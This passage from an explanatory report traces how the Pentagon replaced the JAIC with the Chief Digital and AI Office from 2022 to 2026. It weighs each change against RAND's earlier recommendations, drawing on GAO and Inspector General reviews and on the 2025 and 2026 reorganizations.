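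The accelerator proposal also has a more immediate precedent than RAND's fallback, since Groen had begun turning the JAIC into a service for the rest of the department in 2020. When the final report appeared, Marine Corps Times noted that the centre was preparing to fill the role, with services such as assessments of whether an office was ready to use AI. The commission was largely endorsing a change the JAIC had already started.

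## Did the 2022 reorganization carry out RAND's advice?

The reorganization carried out some of RAND's advice. When the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC in 2022, the Pentagon put a more senior official in charge of AI and tied AI work more closely to the people who managed data. But the new office could not direct the military services' AI spending. In August 2025 the department moved the office further from the deputy secretary in the reporting chain, and five months later gave it a substantial new power over the services' data.

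### How the department built the CDAO

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the post of chief digital and AI officer on December 8, 2021. She opened the office on February 1, 2022, with a memo that attached her earlier order, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, ran the office at first, and Hicks wanted it fully working by June 1.

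The CDAO brought together four offices on different terms:

- The JAIC disappeared into the new office, which Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI data digital services* (2021) described as subsuming it entirely.
- The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists with commercial experience, now answered to the new chief instead of directly to the deputy secretary.
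- The Chief Data Officer worked with the CDAO from day to day but, by law, still reported through the Chief Information Officer. Hicks asked for draft legislation to change that.
- The comptroller's analytics office, which ran a data platform called Advana, joined in February.

The new chief controlled the staff and money of these offices, apart from the Chief Data Officer's separate reporting line. The chief also had the JAIC's acquisition authority, access to the department's data and the right to request waivers of internal rules. In a second February memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks left early research and prototypes to the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO would lead work from operational prototypes to everyday use, and the comptroller would continue to build the department's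 budgets.

The chief reported directly to Hicks. Congress had already given the JAIC a direct line to the deputy secretary in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, and Hicks cited the amended law in her order. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) nevertheless presents the chief's reporting line as a promotion from the JAIC's old place under the Chief Information Officer. The more important changes in 2022 were the chief's rank and the wider range of work.

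Hicks wrote that the department had made progress with data and AI but that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed". She also said the change adopted industry best practice, which was roughly RAND's argument for centralizing. Sherman was more specific, telling reporters that the merger would give the department "end-to-end" cohesion, from collecting data to advanced analytics, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

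None of the three founding memos mentions RAND. They are short orders that cite laws and directives rather than studies, so the omission is only weak evidence that no one had used the report.

### RAND's advice, item by item

In this table, "adopted" means that the department did what RAND advised, whatever its reasons.

| RAND's advice | 2022 to mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce (Option 1) | Not adopted | Not adopted |
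| A council of service AI leaders, with a central AI body in each service (Option 2) | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Regular access to the deputy secretary | Adopted | Partly adopted |
| A five-year road map with baselines and metrics | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Regular reviews of AI spending across the department | Unknown | Partly adopted |
| Central coordination of work on VVT&E | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
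| A VVT&E budget in every AI project | Unknown | Unknown |

The CDAO's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), makes the first verdict fairly easy to reach. The chief had "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO's own people but had to send communications to the services through their civilian secretaries. The chief could only "inform" the Chief Information Officer's certification of information technology budgets.

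The charter did give the chief one power that affected the services, the power to write department-wide policy on data and AI after consulting the affected offices. In the earlier example of an Army system locked into one contractor's data format, the CDAO could have proposed a rule requiring open formats. It could also have raised the contract in the CDAO Council, which it chaired and which was meant to resolve problems with adopting AI. But it could not have cancelled the contract or moved the $40 million.

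The council resembles half of Option 2, although its charter does not reserve seats for the services' AI leaders. As for the other half, a former official told Breaking Defense in 2025 that every service now had an AI component, but that doesn't establish whether those components had the standing RAND wanted.

Access to the deputy secretary improved more clearly. The chief gained a direct reporting line and also became a Principal Staff Assistant, one of the Secretary's senior advisers. Tarraf and colleagues had noted that officials of this rank had standing invitations to the Deputy's Management Action Group, and had recommended that the JAIC's director be heard there once a year. If the group's rules had not changed, the 2022 promotion gave the chief more access than RAND had asked for.

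### Plans and spending

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the department's planning just as the CDAO was starting. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered nine AI strategies and plans and found that none fully described the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. RAND had criticized the lack of baselines and metrics, so the two reviews found different gaps in some of the same planning.

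In November 2023, the department replaced its 2018 AI strategy with a new one for data, analytics and AI. The department promised performance indicators in the new strategy, and guidance in 2024 set out a process for choosing and reviewing them. GAO judged this enough to close its recommendations on strategy and performance.

The DoD Inspector General was less satisfied than GAO in late 2024, and still wanted the CDAO to complete and publish the implementation plan that the 2023 strategy required. The two judgements are compatible, since GAO was checking whether the department had issued suitable guidance. Neither shows that the department had measured its starting position, which RAND considered essential, or written a five-year plan.

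AI spending is harder to follow. In 2022 the department's list of AI activities left out classified work, and GAO found no overall plan for completing the list. The department supplied one later, after the White House budget office asked for a plan to capture AI investments, and GAO closed its recommendation on this too. A better list makes it possible to review AI investments, but there is no clear evidence that the JAIC or the CDAO held the regular reviews that Dana Deasy had promised the Inspector General in 2020.

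The department was reporting 378 AI "use cases" by February 2026, according to GAO's second *Artificial Intelligence* report, published in October 2026. The Inspector General's corrected list in 2020 had 446 entries, but it counted projects. A use case is a particular situation in which the department uses AI, so comparing the two totals doesn't show whether activity fell.

### Testing and oversight

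RAND wanted the JAIC to coordinate work on VVT&E with the offices for research, acquisition and operational testing. Hicks had the CDAO lead AI assurance policy (the rules for establishing that a system is trustworthy) in collaboration with the research and operational testing offices. The 2024 charter also gave it the job of developing test methods and tools. The department therefore adopted much of this advice on paper, but RAND also wanted a scientific advance, which a policy role alone does not provide.

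The CDAO struggled to staff the related oversight work. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026 the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The department's working council on Responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to GAO's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials had trouble learning about other offices' practices while setting up their own governance. RAND had proposed its council and technical workshop partly to prevent such isolation.

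GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI case each. In four cases, respondents said no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. GAO selected the cases, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole department, and Responsible AI covers more than testing. Still, the responses suggest that central guidance was not reliably reaching individual projects.

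### Which of RAND's faults persisted?

Confusion over who does what has been the longest-lasting problem. RAND's interviewees had disagreed about what the JAIC was for. Hicks ordered that its successor, the CDAO, have a charter by June 1, 2022, but the department did not issue one until November 18, 2024. Meanwhile, the DoD Inspector General found that delays to this and other basic documents had left the rest of the department unclear about the CDAO's responsibilities.

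The charter didn't settle the roles of the services and other organizations in joint AI work. GAO had recommended guidance on those roles in 2022, and that recommendation is the only one of its seven still open. Officials planned a second directive to define the roles, then had to revise the charter after the 2025 move. In August 2026 they expected to finish both documents by April 2027, more than seven years after RAND's report.

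The department was also slow to identify its AI workers, for whom RAND had found no job category. In a separate review summarized by FEDweek, GAO found that the department had identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist, but had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The 2024 charter made the CDAO coordinator for developing that workforce, working with the under secretary for personnel. This addressed part of the problem, but the CDAO still needs to know who belongs to the workforce to coordinate its development.

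The Pentagon made more progress on shared terms. In September 2023 the CDAO issued a lexicon for data and AI, drawing on definitions from other federal bodies. The lexicon partly provided what the Inspector General had wanted in 2020.

The department merged key parts of the Joint Common Foundation, the development platform at the centre of the JAIC's 2020 plans, into Advana, and had stopped supporting the platform by September 2025. GAO closed its recommendation after the CDAO described alternatives that programmes had tested and adopted. RAND advised the department to build shared infrastructure, which did not require keeping a particular product, so replacing the platform does not count against the CDAO.

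GAO's closed recommendations are therefore good evidence that the department filled gaps in its paperwork, but weaker evidence that it fixed the underlying faults. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI problems.

### Why did the JAIC end so soon?

RAND had expected the JAIC's role to evolve over ten or more years. The department absorbed the JAIC in the spring of 2022, less than four years after creating it and a little over two years after RAND's report. The JAIC's work was clearly unfinished, as GAO was still asking that spring for a complete list of the department's AI activities.

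The mismatch matters less if the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, continued its work with more power, as it arguably did. The department kept a central AI office and made its head more senior. It also put AI and data under one official, and by 2024 the head of the CDAO was also the department's Chief Data Officer. This fits RAND's diagnosis well. Tarraf and colleagues had reported that poor or unavailable data were a primary barrier for both Project Maven and the JAIC's predictive maintenance prototype. Leaders sometimes received different values for the same fact from different systems, which made them less willing to trust data at all.

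The argument that the reorganization did not carry out RAND's advice is that RAND had found a lack of power over the services, whereas the merger mostly rearranged offices that already belonged to the Secretary's staff. RAND had not proposed combining them. It treated the Chief Data Officer as a separate official with a different job, and mentioned the Defense Digital Service as an example of how to attract talented people. The merger also gave the chief of AI more duties outside AI, such as supplying financial data for the department's audit.

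The second case is stronger on authority, RAND's main concern. The CDAO of 2022 was closest to a mixture of Option 2 and RAND's fallback of central standards and good practice. GAO describes much the same division for Responsible AI, in which the CDAO provides guidance and the services and agencies are responsible for carrying it out. On data, though, the merger was arguably a better remedy than RAND's, because it combined the two jobs instead of relying on two offices to cooperate.

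### The 2025 move

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO (2025) confirmed the move six days later and said it took effect immediately. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, Michael's office took over "authority, direction, and control" of the CDAO.

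Feinberg wanted to put one official in charge of strategy, development and use, and to settle who would look after and pay for the main AI platforms. But the Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". The head of the CDAO now reported to an official below the deputy secretary, much as the JAIC's director had in 2019, although it was a different official.

Jack Shanahan, who had commissioned the RAND study and had since retired, objected in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) that the change would make more sense if the department were much further along in spreading AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought its success would depend on whether AI had enough momentum within the services to keep spreading without a powerful central office. RAND had set a similar condition for winding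 down the JAIC, and both men doubted that the department had met it.

A defense official promised that the move would add no layers of review, and in May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office act much faster. Both worked for the organization they were defending, so their accounts need some outside support. But the Defense Innovation Unit had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this "impeded its influence". Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

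It is unclear how the CDAO's new position fits the law Hicks cited in 2021 on the JAIC's reporting line. Feinberg's memo preserved the office's statutory responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service did not say that he had broken the law, but it noted that Congress could require a particular reporting line for the CDAO too.

### More power from a lower position

Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a memo on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026, a secondary name the Pentagon had used since the previous September). He kept the CDAO under Michael but gave it more power over data than the JAIC had held. The CDAO could now order any part of the department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Anyone who refused had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who would resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary.

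Hegseth also told managers buying AI to require interfaces that another company could use without the main contractor's help. In the earlier example, the Army should therefore no longer buy a system that locks it into one contractor, and the CDAO could order the release of data from the system the Army already had. This comes closer to directive authority than anything in the 2022 memos, but it still doesn't let the CDAO stop a programme or move its money.

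Some of the strategy looks like Option 2. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an AI lead who would work with the CDAO. The deputy secretary and Michael would see demonstrations of progress on seven priority projects every month, far more often than the yearly hearing RAND had suggested. But these sessions were for reporting progress, and Michael would be present. The CDAO's head no longer had the direct line to the deputy secretary that would help most in a disagreement with Michael's office.

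The CDAO also had to track and rank a larger group of AI projects by speed and impact. It would set measures of usage and effect, and the department would rely mainly on those measures when deciding what to fund. This gives the CDAO influence over funding but not control of it, and is the closest the department has come to the spending review RAND wanted. Ranking selected projects could still miss the overlaps and gaps that RAND's department-wide review was meant to find.

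Elsewhere Hegseth moved away from RAND. One heading in the strategy puts competition above centralized planning. RAND had wanted office work to come first, but three of the strategy's seven priority projects concern warfighting and two concern office work. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster AI, and gave Michael a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by law. RAND had accepted that the department would deploy systems before the science of testing matured, but it wanted better guidelines in the meantime. Waiving testing rules could remove pointless delays or useful checks, depending on how Michael uses the board.

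On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows an order by President Trump that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence", and does not reflect a new kind of technology. The office's programmes and contracts continue. However, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's website now named only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the office's best-known programme.
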